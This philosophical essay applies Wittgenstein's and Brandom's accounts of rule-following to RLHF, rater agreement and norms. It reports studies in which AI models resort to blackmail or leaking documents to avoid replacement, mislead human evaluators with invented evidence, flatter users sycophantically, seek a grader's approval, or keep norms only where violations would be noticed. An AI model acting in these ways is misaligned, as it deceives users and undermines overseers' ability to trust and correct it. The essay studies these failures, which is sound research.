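The philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), rejects what he calls regularism, the view that correctness is only regularity. On this view, the rule a model follows is simply whatever regularity its training has produced. But any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as the "+2" pupil's answers below 1000 did. Whatever the pupil writes next will continue one of them, so if regularism were right, nothing he wrote could be a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) quotes Brandom's complaint that such accounts may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

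Brandom rejects the obvious repair of calling a performance wrong if the trainer punishes it, because people can also punish wrongly. A football referee may send off a player who committed no foul and leave the one who did on the pitch. A performance is wrong only if it *deserves* punishment, and whether it does is already a question about norms. Brandom accepts that the explanation never reaches a level without norms, because assessing a performance is itself something a person can do correctly or incorrectly.

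A rater may prefer an answer that gives the wrong year for a battle because it reads more fluently than the accurate one. Under her instructions this is a mistake, but the training calculation records only her preference and raises the inaccurate answer's score. Other raters may outvote her, but only if enough of them know the date. The reward model can also give a high score to an answer that every rater would have disliked.

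Engineers look for both kinds of error. They compare raters, drop unreliable ones, and retrain reward models that have gone wrong. In doing so they treat some rewards as incorrect by a standard, which is the assessment of assessments that Brandom says norms require. But only people make these assessments. The policy receives the sanction without the standard, so a mistaken low score has the same effect on it as a correct one.

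### Commitments or statistics?

Brandom's own account of assessment concerns what people hold one another to. If a neighbour tells you that the chemist's is open, she commits herself to its not being closed, and you can ask how she knows. If she was guessing, you will decide that she was not entitled to the claim and perhaps trust her less next time. Brandom compares this to keeping score, with each speaker tracking what the others are committed and entitled to say. Correcting the neighbour changes her score, and she has to defend her claim or withdraw it.

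The 2026 paper *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* applied this account to language models, and Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) defended and extended its argument. Both papers take the inferentialist view that a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it, what it rules out, and what would count as a reason for it. People maintain these relations by treating one another's claims as correct or incorrect. Children learn them by taking part in this practice, because an adult who corrects a child treats her as responsible for what she said.

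Sambrotta grants that RLHF and other kinds of fine-tuning introduce "elements of correction". But he thinks the model acquires from them a statistical distribution, in which some words typically follow others, and that this differs in kind from a norm about which claims follow from which. He therefore rejects the comparison of a chatbot to a small child who has only partly learned to make assertions. The child has begun to grasp the norms of inference, whereas a chatbot, on his account, responds to norms about which words go together. He calls its outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitments that assertions involve.

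The point about statistics is the weaker part of this argument. RLHF moves a model away from the word patterns of its corpus, towards answers that raters prefer, and raters can mark down an answer because its conclusion does not follow. If the model then draws that conclusion less often, the feedback was about an inference, even though its effect was to change some probabilities. One could also describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between brain cells, without mentioning inferences. This reply does not affect Sambrotta's point about answerability, which concerns how people treat the speaker, not how the speaker works inside.

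Arai and Tsugawa also start from Brandom, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the raters' feedback, and the reward model built from it, determine which of a model's outputs are correct. In their view, negative feedback acts as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and correctness arises in a practice that the model and people share. They think this holds even when models rate one another's answers and no people are present.

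Arai and Tsugawa answer the worry that all of this is only computation with a distinction H. L. A. Hart drew in the philosophy of law. Someone inside a practice sees rules they ought to follow, while an outside observer can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions. Both descriptions can be true. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a process we can describe statistically cannot also involve norms. But it requires someone to be inside the practice. The raters are, but it is disputed whether the model is.

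Their account of correctness also has difficulty explaining how a rater could be mistaken. They point out that if someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably come to treat the new sentence as true. Similarly, if raters consistently marked down ethical answers, the model would probably start giving unethical ones. Arai and Tsugawa use these cases to show that a model's only contact with the world is through the people who supply its data and feedback. But if the feedback determines what is correct, it is hard to say what would be wrong with the unethical answers, so Brandom's objection to sanctions applies here in full.

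Ryan Simonelli defends the models differently in *Sapience without sentience* (2026). Brandom uses "sentience" for the awareness of a creature that feels and acts in its surroundings, and "sapience" for the grasp of concepts, which includes knowing what follows from what. Simonelli's inferentialist approach separates the two, contrary to the common assumption that sapience requires sentience. If he is right, a model's lack of feelings would not by itself show that it has no concepts. Sambrotta replies that models lack accountability as well as sentience, so the remaining question is whether anyone can hold a model to account.

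Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A pretrained model's outputs do not have this function. Fine-tuning a model for correctness may give its outputs the function, but they think the agents that interact with that model still cannot sanction it.

A low reward seems to differ from the correction a person receives for a false statement. The rater who causes it is rarely the person whom the false answer misled, and the misled user can do little to the model except end the conversation. It is also unclear whether the model loses anything, since the low reward only changes its policy slightly. A person caught saying something false loses credibility and must earn it back herself.

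### A norm held as a price

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) argues that rewards would teach a model the wrong kind of thing even if raters never made mistakes. The paper begins with drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. The fine works as a price, which a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay. By contrast, the norm of keeping a friend's secret excludes personal gain as a reason for telling it. That norm can still give way to another, since someone might rightly tell the secret to prevent serious harm.

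Baum and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that negotiates by email and must not disclose the private messages it handles. They set out their argument as seven premises, with conclusions drawn along the way. In simpler words, the premises are:

1. Alignment training influences a policy only through the reward for behaviour that someone or something scores.
2. A reward can instil a norm only as a cost of violating it. It cannot remove an action from the options that the policy weighs, and an agent's policy chooses by weighing gains against costs.
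3. The policy incurs the cost only where the scoring registers the violation.
4. Training also rewards success at the task, and in some scored cases an unnoticed violation is the only way to succeed.
5. Deployed agents mostly act where nobody scores them, can tell and change whether anyone would notice a violation, and may face larger gains than training prepared them for.
6. For some norms, such as keeping confidences, no gain to the task should justify a violation.
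7. Relying on an agent to keep such a norm requires evidence of what it does where nobody would notice, and nobody currently has that evidence.

The first two premises imply that a sufficiently large gain will outweigh any norm learned in this way, even if reviewers catch every violation. If disclosing a message loses 10 points and closing the deal earns 11, disclosing it brings a net gain of 1 point. If reviewers catch only one disclosure in four, the expected penalty falls to 2.5 points, and a deal worth 3 outweighs it. Raising the penalty to 20 points would raise the expected penalty to 5, enough to offset a deal worth 3 but not one worth 6.

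The third premise adds a problem of evidence. Suppose one policy never discloses a message and another refrains only where someone would notice. Training penalizes neither, so its penalties cannot favor the policy that always complies. Under the fourth premise, the problem gets worse. When the negotiation stalls and only disclosure can rescue it, the policy that always complies forgoes the reward for success, and the other policy receives it if nobody notices. Training then makes the less trustworthy policy more likely. The effect grows with what Baum and colleagues call goal pressure, meaning how strongly training rewards finishing the task over stopping or reporting that it is impossible. Under the fifth premise, deployed agents face exactly the situations where the two policies differ.

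Baum and colleagues conclude from the last two premises that compliance with the most important norms should not depend on what the policy chooses. People should remove the option to violate these norms, as an office does when it restricts access to a file. Baum and colleagues also recommend lowering goal pressure, which would make violations rarer but still possible.

Baum and colleagues support their argument by reinterpreting existing experiments. In one 2025 experiment, Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking confidential documents was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve a goal. Models from every developer did so at least occasionally, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The models acknowledged in their written reasoning that the act was unethical and then went ahead. They seem to have recognised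 a norm and let other considerations outweigh it, but the designers had left no harmless way to reach the goal, so the figures don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Baum and colleagues mention that later models reportedly score zero on the test after training on documents about ethical principles and stories about ethical AI. They regard this as evidence only about cases where someone would notice.

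They conclude only that training selects for conditional compliance under goal pressure, not that every trained model complies only conditionally. They make no claim about what the trained network contains. Something that works as a real constraint might develop inside it, but they argue that the training objective does not select for this and that no test of behaviour could confirm it.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because it treats the policy as something that weighs options. A policy might instead have habits, so that some actions hardly ever come up. RLHF multiplies the probabilities of a pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of text by people who regard certain things as out of the question. Light RLHF could preserve that attitude without having to teach it as a penalty. Baum and colleagues can reply that strong rewards for success will weaken the attitude wherever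 it hinders success. The reply is plausible for agents trained for a long time on difficult tasks, but less so for a chatbot with a little RLHF.

Parents can punish only what they notice, yet many adults would not read a friend's diary even if they were alone in the house with it. Either something besides reward and punishment taught them this, or a learner can turn a series of prices into a real prohibition. Baum and colleagues leave room for either explanation. They allow for a constraint that training did not select for, and their claim about prices does not cover training on demonstrations or on documents that explain the norms.

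### Children are drilled too

In Wittgenstein's account, everyone starts learning rules through drill, so if drill disqualified a learner from following rules, nobody would follow any. This is a strong reply to critics who dismiss RLHF as conditioning, because it defeats any argument based on the training mechanism alone. To show that the model doesn't follow rules, critics would have to identify something that it lacks and that a drilled child has or comes to have.

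Hannah Ginsborg says the difference lies in the learner's attitude towards its own response. A child who has learned through drill to count in twos says "42" after "40". She may be unable to state any rule, but she takes "42" to be the appropriate thing to say after the earlier numbers. A parrot that had learned to make the same sounds would not take them to be appropriate to anything. Ginsborg calls the child's attitude *primitive* normativity because she can have it before she grasps the rule.

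Wittgenstein's "+2" pupil also has this attitude, since he is sure that 1004 should follow 1000. Taking a response to be appropriate therefore does not make it correct, but it does give the teacher something to disagree with. This helps to explain why we can correct the pupil but can only retrain the parrot.

It is hard to tell whether a language model has anything like this attitude. A chatbot will say that 42 is the right continuation and explain why, but it learned from text by people who have the attitude, so it would probably produce such sentences with or without it. A 99.9% probability of saying "42" does not settle the matter either, because a well-trained parrot is also very likely to say it. RLHF works the same way whether or not the model has the attitude, because the update needs only the answer and its score.

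Meredith Williams looks instead at how other people treat the learner. A toddler who says "milk" does not yet have all the skills needed to make a request. Her parents treat the word as a request anyway, and as a slightly mistaken one if she is reaching for the juice. They supply the background against which the word counts as right or wrong. On Williams's view, what a novice does counts as part of the practice because people who have mastered it treat it that way while teaching her to take part without their help.

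A rater can do her whole job without granting any such standing. She follows her instructions to pick the better of two pieces of text, as a judge at a flower show picks the better of two roses. The judge applies a standard, and one of the roses may fall well short of it, but she does not correct the rose. If a breeder grows next year's roses from the winners, later roses will come closer to the standard, but still nobody will have corrected one. Raters who follow their instructions therefore meet the condition of assessment, but Williams's account suggests that a teacher also treats the performance as the learner's own attempt.

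Chatbot users often treat answers as attempts. They argue with the model, ask where it got a figure, and tell it that it has misunderstood. The model can reply and change its answer, but the exchange usually doesn't change its parameters unless the developer later uses the conversation for training. RLHF does change the parameters, but the rater need not treat the model as a speaker. A parent who corrects a child's "milk" treats the child as a speaker and also changes how the child goes on to use the word.

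Williams's account also bears on whether the model's position is permanent. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that normative standing is a position among people who assess one another, not an ability that a system could have by itself. He concludes that no benchmark could detect it and that more capable models come no closer to it. At present people do all the assessing and bear all the responsibility, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. Children also get their standing from other people, so the need for others to grant it is no reason to think that a model could never have it.

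Children can assess their teachers in return, which models so far mostly cannot do. A child who has learned to count can tell her teacher that he has skipped a number. Models do now grade other models' answers, which is part of a teacher's job, but a policy that gets a low score for a true answer only becomes less likely to give that answer again.

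## Do the raters form a community?

The second of the four conditions is that the assessment belongs to a shared practice. When a teacher marks a sum wrong, millions of other people who can add would mark it the same way, and she learned to add from some of them. Usually only one of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors judged each comparison. That doesn't rule out a shared practice, since translators often work alone too. Whether the raters share a practice depends on where their standard comes from and who can hold them to it.

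### Hiring people who agree

Researchers have to teach raters the task before using their judgments to train a model. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of RLHF on language models, researchers hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave them written instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, the raters had a set of examples to continue. The researchers later agreed with the raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on a summarising task. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement on either task. Many of the texts were so similar that no choice was clearly right, and even raters who understood the task in the same way often disagreed.

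For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI. They screened candidates on how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and on how often their labels matched the researchers' own. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes similar screening as standard: researchers check how often raters agree with one another and with experts, and keep only those who agree with the experts. This makes later agreement hard to interpret, because it may tell us more about how the raters were selected than about any life they share as a community.

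At OpenAI, though, screening cannot have been the main source of agreement. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6%, so the raters' choices were not just private tastes. Either the instructions or something the raters already had in common must explain the overlap, but the InstructGPT experiments did not separate the two.

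### One definition, many judgements

An experiment on hate speech came closer to separating them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of asking people for labels. *Descriptive* annotation invites people to give their own view, as a survey does. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply a single written view, as moderators do when they enforce a social media company's policy. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

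| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, because people who put most posts in the same category will often agree by accident. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The first group's figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so 73.9% is only a fifth of the way from there to 100%.

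The twenty people given the same short definition agreed with each other no more than the group that reported its feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. This fits well with Wittgenstein's remark in section 242 that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as definitions, since people who shared a definition still applied it differently.

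Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with detailed guidelines were already more like-minded. The guidelines produced their agreement, and the raters might all still have held different views of what is hateful afterwards. High agreement among a company's raters may therefore show only that they are applying the company's rule, not that they share it as a practice of their own.

Raters still have to read and apply detailed guidelines. The "+2" pupil could interpret any sentence in them in his own way, as he did the teacher's examples. The 20 readers rarely did so, because they already shared a great deal, such as a rough knowledge of how people use insults and make jokes. A company can write a rule that its raters do not believe in, but it relies on habits of reading and judging that it did not create.

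Röttger and colleagues see advantages in the prescriptive approach. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, whereas disagreement in a survey of opinions may be what the researchers wanted to find. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view a dataset encodes and object to it. But *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters seldom record which guideline they applied. A developer can therefore see that two raters chose the same answer without knowing whether they had the same reason.

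### Voters or jurors?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that raters can work more like jurors than voters. A juror is supposed to set aside the personal preference a voter would express and ask what the law allows her to conclude, so that any competent jury would reach the same verdict. Similarly, a company can ask raters to apply its rubric and answer on its behalf.

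During training, Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they asked the raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The raters could follow both instructions without changing their minds about what makes an answer good.

Raters also had instructions to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several unpredictable factors and possible outcomes, including that the pumpkin might fall to the ground. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. If they are right about the cause, a sensible instruction helped produce an answer that its writers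 did not want.

Raters differ from jurors in two ways. Jurors argue with one another before they decide, and they have to live under the law they apply. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons went to a single rater, so she had no colleague's verdict to respond to, and the standard she applied governed a chatbot's writing rather than her own. She may have had to follow that standard herself when she wrote demonstrations, but only as part of the same job.

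### Training raters to suit the algorithm

Raters can also learn a standard that comes from the mathematics of the training method. The algorithm has to assume something about how people's values lead to their choices, and researchers usually change that assumption to fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people choose so that they fit the assumption.

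Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered two main assumptions about how people compare clips of behaviour. Under *partial return*, people add up the points earned during each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Under *regret*, they look at how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best available ones. In the paper's lottery example, partial return favours winning over losing, but under regret, buying the ticket is a bad decision even if it wins.

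Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of routes. In the main training experiment, two groups of 10 learned to calculate partial return or regret, worked through an example, and practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs. A third group of 10 received no such training. Both trained groups' choices fitted the intended formula significantly better than the untrained group's.

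Training people to use regret led the algorithm more often to learn a reward function that produced near-optimal play, but training them to use partial return gave comparatively poor results. In a second game, which had a spaceship, people who had learned partial return kept using it, while regret training had no measurable effect on people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to the regret formula, which left less room for improvement.

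Even the wording of the question made some difference. Nine people who were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" leaned slightly more towards partial return than nine who were asked which path they preferred. These are small groups playing a simple game. The two formulas also mostly coincide when a rater judges a single answer from a chatbot, though the researchers expect the method to matter more for models that carry out long tasks.

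Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they do not want to change what people value, only how they express it. This defence is fair up to a point, since an examiner who learns to mark out of 20 instead of 100 has not changed her mind about the essays. But someone who prefers the route with better decisions, and learns in practice to count coins instead, has been corrected to suit the algorithm, as if a teacher were trained to fit the pupil's way of learning. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on InstructGPT, makes a related point about the model's contractors. OpenAI's account of training them and giving them detailed instructions could almost describe the model, and the essay concludes that the human labour "also needs reinforcing".

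### What members of a community do

In an established practice such as counting money, people correct one another. If a customer thinks a shopkeeper has given the wrong change, he says so, and either may turn out to be right. InstructGPT's raters could ask questions in a chat room, but the people who had written the instructions answered them. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money, and they acknowledge that repeated labelling would help to find disagreements. Raters therefore had few occasions to correct one another.

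A child who learns to count can go on to keep a shop or teach other children. InstructGPT's policy did not become one of its raters, although developers now use models to judge other models' answers. Counting also matters outside the lesson, because people want to pay what they owe. The raters compared answers as a paid job and could not see where customers would use them.

These differences do not make rating a sham. Examiners in French also work for pay, follow a marking scheme, and may never meet the candidates. But they speak French, and the candidates who pass can speak it with them and millions of others. The marking scheme serves a practice that exists outside the examination. Perhaps raters need not form a community themselves, as long as their judgements represent one.

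There is some evidence that raters try to form a community. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their judgements when they believed these would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own view to instil norms they thought desirable. They also cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that raters use substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and that their judgements often vary. So raters rely on more than the company's instructions. An employer that wanted only its own rule applied would count some of this as error, but it is also how the norms of a wider community get into the data.

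### Norms as patterns of approval

Leibo and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, have a theory of how such a community maintains its norms. It starts with *conventions*, patterns of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", but another word would do just as well if everyone else used it. A *sanction*, in their sense, is any expression of approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Behaviour is normative when most of a society shares a convention of sanctioning that encourages it.

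People also learn norms by watching or hearing about sanctions on others. If you tell your friends that a president behaved appallingly, the president may never hear of it, but your friends learn what people like you expect of presidents. Newcomers can pick up norms this way, and in time they begin to sanction people too. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will generally adopt existing norms if they can recognise a sanction and already resemble the other members closely enough. Newcomers can fail to recognise sanctions, however. For example, the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly.

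On this account, RLHF is a poor substitute for joining a society. The policy gets no information about who disapproved of whom, and it does not learn to disapprove of others. Leibo and colleagues propose letting communities adapt their own models. Members of a web forum could correct a shared bot when it behaved badly, or correct one another where the bot could learn from the exchange. They would have reason to care about the result because they would have to use the bot afterwards. But this arrangement has a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits from a well-behaved bot but would prefer that someone else do the correcting.

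The forum is closer to Wittgenstein's custom than a rating contract is, but a custom can go badly wrong. Leibo and colleagues mention an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The network's members might agree with one another, correct the bot consistently, and care a great deal about its answers, but the denial would still be false. Leibo and colleagues' theory explains how behaviour comes to count as appropriate within a group, and they accept that norms can be arbitrary or harmful. It does not explain how a whole group can be mistaken, a difficulty Brandom raised about sanctions. People outside the network can appeal to a shared practice of checking evidence to say that it is wrong.

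### Can the background be added as data?

Another Wittgensteinian approach to AI alignment would keep the trainers but record more about them. On this view, people follow rules in similar ways because they share psychological, social and cultural factors, such as temperament, the groups they belong to, and the customs they grew up with. Someone who hears "leave the room and don't leave the room" from a close friend may take it to mean that he should stop paying attention but stay in his seat, which he could not tell from the words alone.

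Training data should therefore show people giving and carrying out instructions in many situations, along with these facts about them. In feedback training, trainers would say whether the model had carried out an instruction satisfactorily, and the model would learn to connect their verdicts with their backgrounds. Developers could also train separate models for different groups. Alignment here means that the machine does what people expect, whether or not it shares their values or has anything like their understanding.

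This would recover some of the hidden context that ordinary RLHF discards. If raters from two countries disagree about whether a reply is rude, a model given each rater's country can learn both customs instead of an average. An engineer may reasonably want nothing more than a model that matches the raters' judgements, but matching them is only rule-conforming behaviour, like that of the tourists on the London escalators.

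Even very full records of a community would leave out its power to settle questions. Suppose a chess player with one minute left accidentally knocks over several pieces and spends 30 seconds putting them back. If the rules don't cover the case, an arbiter has to decide whether the clock keeps running, and the players can appeal or change the rules for next time. A model with enough data might predict the arbiter's decision, but the prediction would not count as a ruling unless the players gave it that status.

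### Feedback without raters

When a model supplies the feedback, the only people left in the procedure may be those who wrote its principles. The model can be very consistent, but asking it the same question a hundred times adds little. Wittgenstein mocks this sort of check in section 265 of the *Investigations*, where he imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. If the model is also a copy of the policy it judges, it resembles Crusoe marking his own work. People can still inspect and overrule its judgements, so how much of the community remains depends on how often they do.

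But the judge and the policy both learned from an enormous amount of text in which people argue, apologise, review books and complain about their neighbours, so neither learned in isolation. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to tell a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already has the information that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, and can follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would. Their theory lets newcomers learn from sanctions on other people, so one could see pretraining as long exposure to such sanctions.

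But pretraining teaches a model to continue the insult as well as the rebuke. Leibo and colleagues note that a suitable prompt can make a model act like a righteous person or a psychopath, and they compare many of its failures to an actor forgetting which part to play. The model learns the practices of many communities without becoming answerable to any of them. RLHF can then favour some of those practices over others, which would help explain how so few raters could have so large an effect. The InstructGPT data were more than 96% English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. Presumably it could follow them because pretraining had taught it how people use those languages.

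## In new cases, does the model follow the raters' standard or seek their approval?

The third condition for correction is that a right answer exists even where the trainer has not yet given one. As with the "+2" pupil, examples alone do not determine that answer. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) gives 16, 10 and 7004 as possible next numbers in the series 2, 4, 8, each produced by a rule that fits the first three numbers.

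Raters make a finite number of choices, and many standards fit those choices. The two standards that matter most in practice are "answer well" and "answer in a way that raters will approve".

When raters judge well, they approve of good answers, so a model that aims to answer well and a model that seeks approval will give the same answer. The two models will answer differently when raters are mistaken. Suppose a user asks which human structures an astronaut could see from the Moon with the naked eye, and all the raters believe the Great Wall of China is one of them. The first model will correctly say that none are visible, while the second will name the Wall.

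When a good answer to a question differs from the one the raters would approve, their ratings favour neither standard if they never judged a similar question. If they did judge one, the ratings favour seeking approval, because "answer well" fails to predict what the raters chose. Random slips by tired raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a mistake that all the raters share can't be distinguished from a preference. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would therefore make the wrong standard, seeking approval, fit better.

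Section 202 of the *Investigations* distinguishes following a rule from thinking that one is following it. The distinction applies to raters, who may be wrong when they think they are picking the accurate answer. In section 258, Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, with only his own impression to tell him that it is the same sensation again. Whatever seems right to the man will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here. If "a good answer" meant "whatever the raters approve", the policy could still get answers wrong by failing to match the raters. But the raters would be in the diarist's position, because whatever they approved would count as good.

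Learners can also continue a rule wrongly when the feedback contains no mistakes. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) describes a small example from training with automatic checkers. Models learned to solve school mathematics problems and put the final answer in a box. The experimenters then asked for the answer after a row of hash signs instead. In four training runs the models became worse at doing this, and nearly all the answers that left out the hash signs still had a box. Before training, only 31 of 1,319 responses had a box but no hash signs. "Put the answer in a box" and "put the answer where the user asks" had earned the same reward during training, and the models partly learned the first. By contrast, models trained to use hash signs supplied a box at least 99.55% of the time when asked for one.

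### More convincing but no more correct

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether approval and correctness diverge in ordinary RLHF. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and compared these judgments with the known answers.

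After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. Although nobody had trained the models to mislead people, some defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed the tests evaluators thought to run.

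The models were small, and the evaluators were short of time, which makes mistakes more likely. But raters paid by the task are often short of time too. The experiment also shows why asking people whether a model has improved can be a poor test of RLHF, because training had made the wrong answers harder for the same kind of judge to detect.

### How agreement becomes a reward

The best-studied way in which approval and correctness differ is *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in raters' choices carries over into the model's behavior. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

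As in the earlier worked example, training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). Suppose that a starting model corrects a mistaken user 80% of the time and agrees with him 20% of the time. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 73% of the time, the agreeing answer's reward is 1 higher. After training, the model will agree about 40% of the time if β is 1 and about 65% of the time if β is 0.5. Shapira and colleagues point out that training barely increases agreement in a model that starts out confident of the facts, because a very rare answer stays rare after the multiplication.

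In general, they prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when, among the starting model's answers, agreeing with the user correlates positively with exp(*r*/β). It isn't enough for raters to usually prefer agreement. For example, suppose the starting model gives one correction half of the time and otherwise picks one of ten agreeing answers with equal probability. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.4 in favour of agreement, while a 1% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 against it, so the average reward for agreement is about 0.1 lower than the reward for the correction.

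Very light training, with a large β, would make this model agree slightly less often. With β at 1, it would agree 57% of the time instead of 50%, because the absurd answer becomes very unlikely and the nine plausible ones become more likely. The same ratings can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how strongly engineers optimise.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken user, who might say "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake received a higher average reward than those that corrected it.

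The experimenters tested whether these gaps predict behaviour by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less so where it favoured correction. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. They instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, so the 30–40% figure measures how the reward models score such answers, not how often a chatbot flatters people.

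Some raters may reward a false answer because they find agreement kinder or more polite, even when they know the answer is false. Others may share the user's mistake, as in the Great Wall case. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that rater is certain to share the user's mistake, though they have not tested this.

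A chatbot's thumbs-up button is an extreme case of this arrangement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. That May, the company said that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

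Before the release, the standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Like the users, the testers were only giving their opinion of the model's answers, but they were not the people it was flattering.

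Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way, although earlier work reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The penalty must apply only where the user is wrong, so someone or something other than the approving rater must know which users are wrong.

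### Siding with the grader

Sycophancy shows that training on approval can favour false answers, but not that a model has learned to aim at approval. A model might agree with users out of habit, just as a person might pick up an accent without trying to please anyone. To find out what a model aims at, researchers need a case in which pleasing the judge and doing what the designers wanted lead to different actions.

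In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such cases by changing what models believed about their graders. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their grader is the automatic process that scores a model's code in training, not a human rater.

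In one study, researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which described the preferences of the grader and of OpenAI's leadership as facts. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise this as a test. In one version of the documents, the grader likes double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party likes, so the model has no example of an AI system to copy. If models trained on the first version use double quotation marks much more often than models trained on the second, they are following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

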